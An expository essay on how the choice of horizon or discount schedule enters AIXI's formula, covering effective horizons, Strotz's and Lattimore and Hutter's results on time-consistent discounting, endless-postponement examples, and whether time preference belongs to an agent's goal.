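# Discount functions and planning horizons in AIXI: part of the goal or part of the intelligence?

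## AIXI and why its formula needs a time weighting

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent. Its formula describes how an agent with unlimited computing power would act in a world it initially knows nothing about. Marcus Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, built the model by combining sequential decision theory, which covers an agent that already knows the probabilities of everything that can happen, with Ray Solomonoff's older theory of induction, which supplies probabilities to an agent that doesn't know them. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and researchers treat it as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its fourteen authors, still calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

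The AIXI formula needs a rule for weighing reward at one time against reward at another, either a cut-off date or a list of weights. The formula is often read as having two parts, intelligence (predicting the world and planning ahead) and a goal (the reward), but neither part contains such a rule. It is not obvious whether the rule is part of what an agent wants, part of how intelligent it is, or part of something else.

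### The formula, term by term

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step $k$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ to its environment, which returns an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_k$. Rewards can be very sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess game in which the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other move.

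AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Its starting probabilities, called the universal prior, give a program of $\ell$ bits weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, since simpler hypotheses get more weight among those that fit the evidence. When an observation or a reward contradicts a program, AIXI drops that program. If only two programs survive, one 10 bits long and the other 12, the shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80 percent and the longer one 20 percent.

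In its simplest version, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right-hand end. $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program for it and $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that turn the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into exactly the observations and rewards under consideration. Up to a constant factor, that total is the probability of one particular future.

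The square bracket holds the total reward that the agent would collect in that future from the present step $k$ to step $m$. Sums and maximisations alternate to the left of the bracket. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might send back at one step, and each $\max$ then selects the agent's best action given what it has seen. They must follow the order of time because a later choice can depend on an earlier observation. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns an action instead of a value. The full formula selects the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward from now to step $m$, with simpler worlds counting for more.

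### Intelligence in one half, the goal in the other

Hutter names universal learning and planning as the agent's two key elements. The sum over programs counts as universal learning because Solomonoff proved that predictions from the universal prior converge to the true probabilities whenever these are computable. The planning consists of alternating sums and maximisations, which search the whole tree of possible futures.

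The reward is different because it comes from outside the agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) expected that humans would eventually act as the environment and use the reward to dictate what counts as good.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of separation the orthogonality thesis, and defended it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. For example, a superintelligent agent could in principle devote itself to counting grains of sand. The thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

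AIXI looks much like a formal version of that thesis. Its formula has separate parts for prediction and planning, and the goal enters only through the rewards $r_k$. A designer can change the rule that generates these rewards without changing anything else. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that rewards can encode essentially arbitrary tasks. Strictly speaking, though, an AIXI that plays chess and an AIXI that sorts mail have the same final goal, which is reward. The paper therefore generalises the model to maximise some other utility function, which makes the final goal itself an input.

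In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) implemented a family of such agents, including "knowledge-seeking" agents that ignore external reward. One of these gets its utility from information gain, the drop in its own uncertainty about which environment it is in. In the implementation, the knowledge-seekers differ from the AIXI-style agent only in their utility functions. They explore instead of collecting reward, even though they use the same learning rule and planner.

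The two-halves reading fits so far, but the notation in that paper also includes a discount function. It labels the value of a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) with the policy, the environment, the utility function and the discount function. By default, Aslanides and colleagues use external reward for the utility function and geometric discounting for the discount function. These settings are separate, so anyone who changes the utility function still has to specify how to weight time.

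### What neither half supplies

The formula above does not specify the horizon $m$, the last step whose reward counts. Neither the universal prior nor the reward signal determines it.

The horizon can change which action is best even when the agent's beliefs and the rewards stay the same. Suppose a box has two buttons, and pressing either one permanently disables the other. Two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 12, still fit everything the agent has seen. In the 10-bit world, the left button gives a reward of 1 once and the right button gives nothing. In the 12-bit world, the right button gives a reward of 1 at every step from now on and the left button gives nothing. The agent assigns these worlds probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. Pressing left therefore has an expected reward of 0.8, while pressing right has an expected reward of 0.2 for each step up to the horizon. Left is better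 with three steps to go (0.8 to 0.6), but right is better with five (1.0 to 0.8).

If $m$ goes to infinity so that every reward counts, the total reward can be infinite for many policies at once. The total is infinite for a policy that earns 1 at every step, for one that earns 1 at every second step, and for one that earns nothing for a thousand years and then earns 1 at every step. Picking the policy with the largest total therefore gives no way to rank them.

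Using the average reward per step over an infinite future doesn't remove the need for a time weighting. Hutter points out that a finite number of terms has no effect on this average. In simple environments where the average exists, an agent could behave arbitrarily badly for the first million steps, then switch to the best policy, and score the same as an agent that behaved perfectly throughout. In more general environments, the average may not converge.

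Another option is to compute the best action for each finite lifetime $m$ and take the limit as $m$ grows. Hutter shows how to define this limit so that it always exists, but gives an example in which it fails badly. An agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row may then take $l$ days of holiday. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and each day of work gives 0. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is 10 days of work followed by 100 of holiday. With 10,100 days, it is 100 of work followed by 10,000 of holiday. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, so in the limit it works forever and earns no reward, the worst possible result. The agent knows the rules from the start, so the failure has nothing to do with learning.

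That leaves two ordinary remedies. Someone can pick a last step, or someone can attach weights to future rewards such that the weights have a finite sum. (It is also possible to admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed a fixed bound, which moves the restriction from the agent to the world.)

Hutter acknowledged this from the beginning, writing in the 2000 report that the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model lies in the choice of lifespan or horizon. He repeats the phrase in the 2003 exposition for the horizon function, which allows the horizon to change with the agent's age. Both texts also call the model parameter-free or parameterless, which is true only if the horizon is set aside. The same exception applies to his definition of intelligence. One policy counts as at least as intelligent as another if it yields at least as much expected reward under the universal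 prior after every possible history, and Hutter calls this ordering free of parameters "except $m_k$", where $m_k$ is the horizon.

The horizon is not the only free choice in AIXI's definition. Hutter regarded the choice of the universal computer $U$, which determines the prior, as a slight matter, but Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Unlike the horizon, though, the prior clearly belongs among the agent's beliefs.

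The same contrast appears in Genewein and colleagues. They describe Bayesian updating and the universal prior as motivated from first principles and not arbitrary. But they say that the trade-off between near and distant reward in tasks without a fixed end has no unique optimal solution, and that somebody has to choose a discounting scheme.

How much the choice of horizon matters depends on the environment. If the agent only predicts a sequence that its guesses cannot influence, the best guess at each step is the same for every horizon. If the agent's task divides into independent episodes, such as separate games of chess, any horizon longer than an episode leads to the same moves. The horizon matters when an action changes the rewards the agent can get later. Even within one game of chess, an agent that maximises only the next reward plays very badly, and Hutter adds that finer rewards based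 on piece counts would not fix this.

### Discount schedules and effective horizons

A discount schedule (or discount function) lists the weight an agent gives to reward at each future step. Leike defines it as a sequence of nonnegative numbers $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3, \ldots$ with a finite sum. In AIXI's formula, the bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ then becomes $[\gamma_k r_k+\gamma_{k+1}r_{k+1}+\cdots]$. A fixed lifetime is the special case in which the weight is 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of AIXI*).

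The weight still left at step $k$ is the normaliser,

$$\Gamma_k := \gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\gamma_{k+2}+\cdots$$

Dividing the weighted reward by $\Gamma_k$ keeps it on the same scale whatever the agent's age. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the result. The weights' finite sum also guarantees that a best policy exists, provided that rewards are bounded and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts.

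Most schedules never reach zero, so they have no horizon in the strict sense. The effective horizon takes its place. It is the number of steps ahead that hold all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight:

$$H_k(\varepsilon) := \min\{h : \Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k \le \varepsilon\}$$

For geometric weights, $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ with a constant $\gamma$ below 1, the ratio $\Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k$ is $\gamma^h$. This doesn't depend on the current step $k$, so the agent's horizon is the same length at step 10 as at step 10 million. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the ratio first drops below $\varepsilon$ at $h=59$ for $\gamma=0.95$ and at $h=299$ for $\gamma=0.99$, which is about five times as long.

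With power weights, by contrast, the agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age. If $\gamma_t=1/t^2$, the remaining weight at step $k$ is about $1/k$, so the ratio is about $k/(k+h)$, which reaches 0.05 when $h$ is 19 times $k$. The agent effectively looks 1,900 steps ahead at step 100 and 190,000 steps ahead at step 10,000. With a steeper schedule, $1/t^3$, the multiple falls from 19 to about 3.5.

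The table lists these alongside other common schedules. Some schedules need weights that depend on both the present step $k$ and the step $t$ at which the reward arrives. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) includes this generalisation in its definitions.

| Schedule | Weight at step $k$ on reward at step $t$ | Someone must choose | 5 percent effective horizon at step $k$ |
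|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | $m$ | 95 percent of the steps left, shrinking with age |
| Moving window | 1 for the next $H$ steps, then 0 | $H$ | 95 percent of $H$ at every age |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma$ | 59 steps for 0.95 and 299 for 0.99, at every age |
| Power | $1/t^{\beta}$ with $\beta>1$ | $\beta$ | about $19k$ for $\beta=2$ |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | $\kappa$ | none, because the weights have an infinite sum |

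Economists often use the hyperbolic schedule to describe how people discount. Its weights have no finite sum, so Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the whole denominator to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite and changes little else. Hyperbolic and moving-window schedules are both sliding schedules, meaning that the weight depends only on the delay from now and the agent reapplies the same list of weights at each step. This can affect time consistency, which is whether an agent sticks to its own plans.

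Every row of the table has an entry in the third column, and this is what bothered Hutter about the standard remedies. Geometric discounting makes the infinite sum converge, and it has a natural interpretation if the agent has probability $\gamma$ of surviving each step. But it introduces a time scale of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, 100 for $\gamma=0.99$, which is as arbitrary as a lifetime, and pushing $\gamma$ towards 1 brings back the problems of an infinite horizon. Hutter called it "no real solution" in his 2000 report. His favourite, the universal discount, bases its weights on the complexity of the step number, but it is also one schedule among many.

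### Two agents that differ only in their schedule

Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment that makes the difference easy to see. An agent can collect a single prize at any time, and the prize grows the longer it waits: 1/2 immediately, 2/3 after one step, and $(n+1)/(n+2)$ after $n$ steps. An agent with geometric weights should wait for the $n$ that maximizes $\gamma^n(n+1)/(n+2)$.

Suppose two agents have the same universal prior, reward signal and unlimited computing power, and both have seen enough to be sure of these rules. The agent with $\gamma=0.95$ waits three steps and takes a prize of 0.8. The agent with $\gamma=0.99$ waits eight steps and takes 0.9, though waiting nine steps would score exactly as well. A third agent with a fixed lifetime of 100 steps would wait until its last step and take 100/101.

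The two geometric agents choose different plans because they weight time differently, not because either has miscalculated. Under the 0.95 schedule, waiting three steps scores 0.69 and waiting eight scores 0.60. Under the 0.99 schedule, the same plans score 0.78 and 0.83. Each agent can work out exactly what the other will do and get, and would still judge the other's plan to be a mistake.

One could say that the agents have different goals, since one of them cares less about what happens eight steps from now. One could also say that they have the same goal, which is reward, and that the more patient agent is better at achieving it because it gets the larger reward. The formula works equally well with either schedule, so it doesn't settle which description is right.

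## Which discount schedules keep an agent to its plans

An agent that plans afresh at every step may prefer a different plan from the one it made a step earlier, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Whether this can happen depends on how the agent's discount weights at one step relate to those at the next. Economists studied this problem long before AIXI existed, and Lattimore and Hutter built on their findings.

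### Samuelson's formula and Strotz's result

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the usual formula for valuing future reward in 1937. In discrete steps, a person at step $k$ gives a stream of rewards the value

$$V_k=\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d_{t-k}\,r_t$$

The weight $d_{t-k}$ depends only on the delay $t-k$, so this is a sliding schedule. Samuelson used exponential weights, the continuous-time version of geometric ones. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), he mainly wanted to measure utility, and thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of it. But he noticed that a person with exponential weights who reconsiders at every moment will spend exactly what they would have planned to spend at the start.

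Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out what happens with other weights. His example is a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and can revise the plan at any time. Suppose the stock is 110 units and has to last three years, and the person's weights on this year, next year and the year after are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, into 60, 30 and 20 units. A year later, 50 units remain, and the person puts a weight of 1 on the current year and 1/2 on the next. The best division is now about 33 and 17, so the person overspends by the standard of the original plan despite having learned nothing new. Strotz called people who don't notice this pattern in themselves spendthrifts.

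With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 there is no such conflict, because the original and revised plans both divide the last two years' consumption two to one. Strotz proved that a discount function based on delay guarantees this agreement only if it is exponential. He called this the "harmony case", in which a person planning in 1956 weighs 1957 against 1958 exactly as they will when 1957 arrives.

Strotz also separated two reasons for caring more about one day than another. Someone might look forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because the day is close, or because it is their birthday. The birthday stays on the same date as time passes, so only weights that depend on closeness can make a person abandon a plan.

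### A separate list of weights for each age

Samuelson's formula uses the same delay weights throughout a person's life. This doesn't fit people well, since children plan a few months ahead while adults think about retirement. The formula also rules out some useful artificial agents, such as the power-weighted agent, whose effective horizon grows with age.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, asked whether any schedule other than the geometric one leads to consistent behaviour. His answer was to attach a single list of weights $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3, \ldots$ to dates instead of delays and to use it at every age. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, then found every schedule that works. They let an agent at step $k$ use its own list, in which $d^k_t$ is the weight on reward at step $t$. The agent at step $k$ therefore maximises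 the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t\, r_t$$

The lists for all ages form the columns of an infinite table called a discount matrix. In a sliding schedule, each column is the previous column moved down by one place.

A discount matrix is time-consistent if, in every environment, the lists for any two ages give the same best policies for the situations that still lie ahead. A policy covers every possible observation, so an agent that changes course after a surprising observation can still be consistent, provided its policy already specified that response. Because the definition requires agreement in every environment, an agent with an inconsistent matrix may still never change a plan, if its own environment never gives it a reason to.

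Theorem 13 in the paper is that a discount matrix is time-consistent exactly when, for each age $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

Each later list of weights must be a positive multiple of the first list from that age on. The agent may scale all its weights by the same factor as it gets older, but it may not change how much one future step counts relative to another.

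The table applies this test to steps 4 and 5. It gives the weight on step 5 as a fraction of the weight on step 4, first as the agent assigns them at step 1 and then as it assigns them at step 4.

| Schedule | Seen from step 1 | Seen from step 4 | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 10 steps | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Power, $1/t^2$ | 0.64 | 0.64 | Yes |
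| Moving window of 4 steps | 0 | 1 | No |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | No |

The theorem assumes that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a list has an infinite sum, as the hyperbolic one does, the theorem covers only environments in which the weighted reward still to come shrinks to zero whatever the agent does.

The central idea predates the paper. Strotz had observed that the discount functions at two dates must be positive multiples of each other, but he considered only shifted copies of one function. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) credits the economist Burness with the first proof, in 1976, of a continuous-time counterpart. In that version, the weight must be the product of one factor that depends on the decision date and another that depends on the consumption date,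 corresponding to $\alpha_k$ and $d^1_t$.

### Why the lists must be proportional

For one half of the proof, suppose the list of weights for each later age $k$ is the first list multiplied by a positive number $\alpha_k$. A policy's score is the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight. Multiplying every weight by $\alpha_k$ therefore multiplies every policy's score by $\alpha_k$, which leaves their order unchanged, so a policy that was best under the first list is still best under the list for age $k$. The weights on steps before $k$ make no difference, because the agent has already received those rewards.

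For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter take any matrix that breaks the rule and build an environment in which the agent changes its mind. The environment offers a single choice, at step $k$. The agent can have a reward of $r$ at step $t_1$ or a reward of 1 at a later step $t_2$, and it gets nothing at any other time. Under a list $d$, the earlier reward is better when $r\,d_{t_1}$ is greater than $d_{t_2}$, which means when

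$$r>\frac{d_{t_2}}{d_{t_1}}$$

The ratio on the right is the smallest early reward that would make the agent stop waiting. If the list for age $k$ is not proportional to the first list, the two lists give different ratios for some pair of steps. Lattimore and Hutter set $r$ halfway between these ratios. The agent then prefers the earlier reward under one list and the later reward under the other, so at step $k$ it abandons the plan it made at step 1.

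In the hyperbolic row of the table, the ratio between steps 5 and 4 is 0.8 seen from step 1 and 0.5 seen from step 4. Suppose the agent can take either a reward of 0.65, the midpoint of these ratios, at step 4 or a reward of 1 at step 5. At step 1, the smaller reward is worth $0.65/4\approx0.16$ and the larger one $1/5=0.20$, so the agent plans to wait. At step 4, the smaller reward is worth 0.65 and the larger one only 0.5, so the agent takes the smaller one.

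The proof can't use a ratio if a weight is zero, so it deals separately with a step that has positive weight in one list and zero weight in the other. The environment offers a choice between a reward of 1 at that step and no reward. Taking the reward is strictly better under the list with positive weight, but both options are equally good under the other, so the sets of best policies differ. If the weights rise over time, the midpoint can also exceed 1, the largest reward the theorem allows. Dividing both rewards by the midpoint fixes this without affecting the choice made under either list.

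The 2011 version of the paper proves this half differently. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the two rewards at step 1. It must still be indifferent at step $k$, because otherwise it would rule out one of two policies it had considered equally good. The agent can be indifferent at both steps only if the two ratios are equal.

### Why a consistent sliding schedule must be geometric

Strotz's result follows from Theorem 13 in one line. Take a sliding schedule that is also time-consistent, and compare the lists for ages 1 and 2:

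$$\alpha_2\,d^1_{t+1}=d^2_{t+1}=d^1_t$$

The left equality is the theorem's condition. The right equality holds because the schedule slides, so the agent at age 2 gives step $t+1$ the same weight it gave step $t$ at age 1. Dividing by $\alpha_2$ shows that each weight in the first list is the same fraction, $1/\alpha_2$, of the weight before it, which is geometric discounting with $\gamma=1/\alpha_2$.

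Some common human preferences fit a sliding schedule that isn't geometric. Many people would rather have \$50 in three years and three weeks than \$20 in three years, but would rather have \$20 now than \$50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic weights with $\kappa=1$ per week produce both preferences. The \$50 is worth \$12.50 now if it arrives in three weeks, which is less than \$20. If both payments are three years later, the \$20 is worth about 13 cents now and the \$50 about 31 cents. Geometric weights can't produce both preferences, because waiting three more weeks multiplies the value by $\gamma^3$ no matter when the wait begins.

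These answers don't prove that anyone is inconsistent. Drouhin points out that most such experiments ask about several delays on a single day. These people may weight rewards by date rather than by delay, in which case they will still want to wait for the \$50 when the three years are up. To find out, an experimenter has to ask the same people again later.

Drouhin gives an example of weights that look hyperbolic but are consistent. A person of age $t$ gives consumption at age $s$ a weight of $t/s$. As $s$ increases, the weight falls from 1 towards 0 more and more slowly, as in ordinary hyperbolic discounting. But the weight is the product of $t$ and $1/s$, so the person never has a reason to change plans. At 20 they value something a year away at 20/21 of its immediate value, or 95 percent, and at 60 they value it at 60/61, or 98 percent. They become more patient with age, and their earlier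 plans already allow for this. The power schedule works the same way.

Many economists came to believe that only exponential discounting is consistent, which Drouhin attributes to a misreading of Strotz. Strotz's model has a discount function based on delay, but it also lets the utility of consumption vary with the date. Any weight attached to a date can go into the utility function, and so can the exponential factor. In that model, then, it is partly a matter of notation whether a weight on a future date counts as discounting or as part of what the person values.

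To stay consistent without geometric weights, an agent has to keep track of the date. A geometric agent can respond to the same situation in the same way every time, because its relative weights for different delays are the same at every step. An agent with power weights may need to respond differently at step 10 and at step 1,000. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to bring hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning overlooked this need for time-dependent policies. In the paper's comparison, a time-consistent method that tracks the date reaches high returns faster than the earlier method and outperforms it.

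### An agent that postpones forever

Lattimore and Hutter show that breaking the rule can leave an agent with no reward at all, using the growing prize described earlier (1/2 immediately, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on).

Suppose the agent has a moving window of two steps, so it counts only the reward at the current step and the next. At step 1 it can stop for a reward of 1/2, or wait and stop at step 2 for 2/3. It waits, planning to stop at step 2. But at step 2 the window includes step 3, so the agent can stop for 2/3 or wait and stop at step 3 for 3/4. It waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never collects any reward.

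A longer window doesn't help. With a window of 100 steps, the agent always plans to stop at the last step, which is always 99 steps away. The agent knows the rules of the environment exactly and correctly finds the best plan under its current weights at every step, so the problem isn't a lack of knowledge.

A geometric agent with $\gamma=0.9$ stops. At step 1, its options have these values:

| Stop at | Prize | Value at step 1 |
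|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Step 3 | 3/4 | 0.6075 |
| Step 4 | 4/5 | 0.583 |

The best plan is to stop at step 3. When the agent reconsiders at step 2, stopping at steps 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.667, 0.675 and 0.648. These are the values from one step earlier, all divided by 0.9, so their order is unchanged and step 3 is still best. At step 3, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.72, so the agent stops as planned and collects 3/4.

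Hutter had used almost the same environment in 2006 to show that two different problems can make an agent wait forever. The moving-window agent does so because it departs from its plan at every step. An agent built as the limit of ever longer lifetimes also waits forever, much as it works forever in the holiday example, but it is following its plan, which is to wait.

An inconsistent schedule doesn't always cause trouble here. With hyperbolic weights and $\kappa=1$, the prize after $n$ steps is worth $1/(n+2)$, which is largest for $n=0$, so the agent takes 1/2 immediately and has no later plan to abandon. Lattimore and Hutter make a similar point about game-playing programs, many of which search to a fixed depth. This amounts to a moving window, yet serious inconsistency seems rare among these programs. They argue that this is because most strategic games don't reward players the way the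 growing prize does.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports a simulation of endless postponement. The agent knew its environment and could take a reward of 4 at every step or give that up for several steps to earn 1,000. At one setting of the hyperbolic schedule, it planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one, but it never did. All 200 of its actions broke the previous step's plan. It earned 792 in total, while an agent that always went for the large reward would have earned 33,000. The researchers found no inconsistent actions under geometric or power weights. However, the effect they report for $\kappa$ is the opposite of what their formula implies, so the simulation is better evidence that the pattern can occur than of which settings cause it.

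An agent that knows its weights will change could take its later choices into account when choosing its present action, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that a stable plan of this kind always exists. The agents above instead assume at each step that they will carry out the plan they have just made.

### AIXI with a fixed lifetime and with a moving window

AIXI with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent. Its list is the same at every age, so every $\alpha_k$ is 1.

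The same fact is visible in AIXI's formula. After one action and one percept, AIXI is at the start of one branch of the tree of futures that it searched at step 1. The branch still ends at step $m$ and contains the same future rewards. For that branch, the original calculation had already excluded any programs that the percept contradicts, so learning gives AIXI no reason to depart from its policy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which analyses agents of this family, uses a fixed lifetime to ensure time consistency.

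With a moving window, the tree gets a new layer at every step. If the window is three steps long, AIXI at step 1 counts rewards at steps 1 to 3 and gives step 4 a weight of 0. At step 2, it gives step 4 a weight of 1. No multiple of 0 equals 1, so the two lists of weights can't be proportional. AIXI may then find that its plan from step 1 looked good only because it ignored step 4. If it has seen enough to be sure it faces the growing prize, it will postpone forever, like the simpler agent. If its actions can't affect later rewards, as when it only predicts a sequence, the new layer doesn't affect its choices and it keeps to its plan.

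Replacing a short fixed window with a horizon that grows with age does not necessarily keep an agent to its plans. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* warns that a growing horizon such as $m_k=k^2$ can lead to very poor performance. Suppose an agent with this horizon first meets the growing prize at step 2. It plans to stop at step 4, but at step 3 it plans to stop at step 9, and at step 4 it plans to stop at step 16. The last change occurs because step 16 counts for nothing at step 3 and counts fully at step 4. Power weights also make an agent more far-sighted as it ages, but they cause no reversals, because the relative importance of steps 9 and 16 is the same at every age.

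### Schedules that are nearly consistent

Computers round numbers, so a program meant to use geometric weights may use slightly different ones at different steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a tiny departure from the rule can't lead to a loss as bad as endless postponement.

They measure the loss from the point of view of the agent at step 1. Let $V^{*}_{d^1}$ be the value of its best plan under its first list. Let $V^{\pi_D}_{d^1}$ be the value, under the same list, of what it will really do if it follows its newest plan at every step. The difference is the agent's regret. The distance between the lists for two neighbouring ages is the total difference between their weights on the steps they share:

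$$\Delta_{k,k+1}=\sum_{i=k+1}^{\infty}\left|d^k_i-d^{k+1}_i\right|$$

Theorem 15 then gives an upper limit on the regret:

$$V^{*}_{d^1}-V^{\pi_D}_{d^1}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\Delta_{k,k+1}$$

Here $t$ is the step from which the expected remaining reward, weighted by the first list, is at most $\varepsilon$ whatever the agent does.

The proof replaces one list at a time. It starts with the gap in value between the original plan and the agent's actual behaviour, both scored with the first list. Scoring them with the second list changes the gap by at most $\Delta_{1,2}$, because no reward exceeds 1. Under the second list, the plan the agent makes at step 2 is at least as good as the original, so replacing the original with it can't shrink the gap. The proof repeats these two changes for each later list up to step $t$, where the remaining gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

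For example, if rounding makes neighbouring lists differ by a total of one billionth and only the first 1,000 steps matter, the agent loses at most about one millionth of a unit of reward. Lattimore and Hutter also apply the bound to an agent that can compute only a limited number of steps ahead.

The bound is informative only when the lists are close. For the two-step window and the growing prize, neighbouring lists differ by 1 and two such differences count, so the theorem limits the regret to 2. That limit adds nothing, because two steps of reward can never total more than 2. The actual regret is 2/3, since the agent planned to collect 2/3 and got nothing. The lists also have to be on a common scale, because doubling every weight in a later list increases the distance without changing behaviour.

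No general bound built from these distances could be much lower. In Theorem 17, Lattimore and Hutter construct cases in which the regret almost reaches the limit. At each age, the agent in their example ignores the reward at the current step and gives full weight to the later steps before step $t$. It can start collecting a steady income whenever it likes, and the income is slightly higher if it starts one step later. Since the current step has no weight, a delay appears to cost nothing, so the agent keeps delaying until the income is gone. For $t=12$ and an income that starts at 0.99 per step, the agent at step 1 expects to earn 0.99 for ten steps, or 9.9 in total. It ends up with a reward of 0.01 at step 12, to which its first list gives no weight. The regret is 9.9 and the bound is 10.02. (The 2011 version of the bound had an additional term for the distance between the first list and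 the list at step $t$, which the later version removes.)

### Any first list will do

Theorem 13 fixes how the lists of weights at different ages must relate, but it does not restrict the first list. A designer can choose any list, however steep or flat, as long as a best policy exists, and get a time-consistent agent by using that list at every age. Lattimore and Hutter note that every consistent schedule arises in this way, apart from differences of scale. The designer therefore has to choose only one list instead of a separate one for every age.

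The weights don't have to decline steadily. Drouhin describes a person whose weights rise and fall with the seasons, so that enjoyment in summer always counts for more than enjoyment in winter. This preference is unusual but consistent, because the person's view of how much July matters relative to January stays the same from month to month.

Researchers who need more than consistency have to add conditions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) takes a single list of weights with a finite sum as its general case, in line with the theorem. But it extends its results only to lists that decay faster than a geometric one, because the effective horizon then stays below a fixed limit at every age. Power weights don't meet this condition, although they are just as consistent.

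An agent can keep to its plans and still save little for the future. Strotz noted in a footnote that one of his spendthrifts might behave more conservatively than a consistent person who discounts more steeply. The spendthrift with 110 units consumes 60 in the first year and, after revising the plan, about 33 in the second and 17 in the third. A person who starts with the same amount and has weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100 consumes 99 units in the first year, 10 in the second and 1 in the third, as planned.

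## The view that time preference belongs to the goal

One proposal is that whoever chooses an agent's first list of weights chooses part of its goal. An agent that gives step 1,000 almost no weight hardly cares what happens then, just as Bostrom's sand-counting agent cares about nothing except sand.

### One utility function over whole histories

A history is the full record of what an agent does and observes. An agent with a reward signal and a single list of weights gives every history $h$ a number,

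$$u(h)=\gamma_1r_1+\gamma_2r_2+\gamma_3r_3+\cdots$$

and tries to make the expected value of that number as high as possible. If its schedule is time-consistent, it can use the same function for its whole life, because by Theorem 13 its later lists only rescale the first. An agent with a moving window has no such function, because it may rank the same two histories one way at step 1 and the other way at step 2.

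The agent's choices depend on the rewards and the weights only through $u$. In the growing-prize environment, the agents with $\gamma=0.95$ and $\gamma=0.99$ disagree about whether a history with a prize after three steps is better than one with a larger prize after eight. If two people disagreed this way about outcomes they both fully understood, we would ordinarily say they wanted different things.

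In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter rewrite AIXI in this form. A utility function assigns a nonnegative number to every history, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal prior. Percepts no longer need to include rewards, and the formula has no separate horizon or discount schedule. The discounted sum above is one possible utility function. Another might assign 1 to histories in which a red light comes on before step 100 and a green light follows it, and 0 to all others, which is not naturally a weighted sum.

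The far future still has to count for less and less, because Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous: a long enough initial part of a history must determine its utility to any desired precision. The discounted sum is continuous when rewards lie between 0 and 1, since the rewards after step $n$ can add at most $\Gamma_{n+1}$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is an agent without discounting that can press a button once, for a reward of $1-1/t$ if it presses at step $t$. Never pressing has a utility of 0, but a history that is identical for the first 999 steps has a utility of 0.999 if the agent presses at step 1000. Pressing one step later always increases the reward, so no policy is best.

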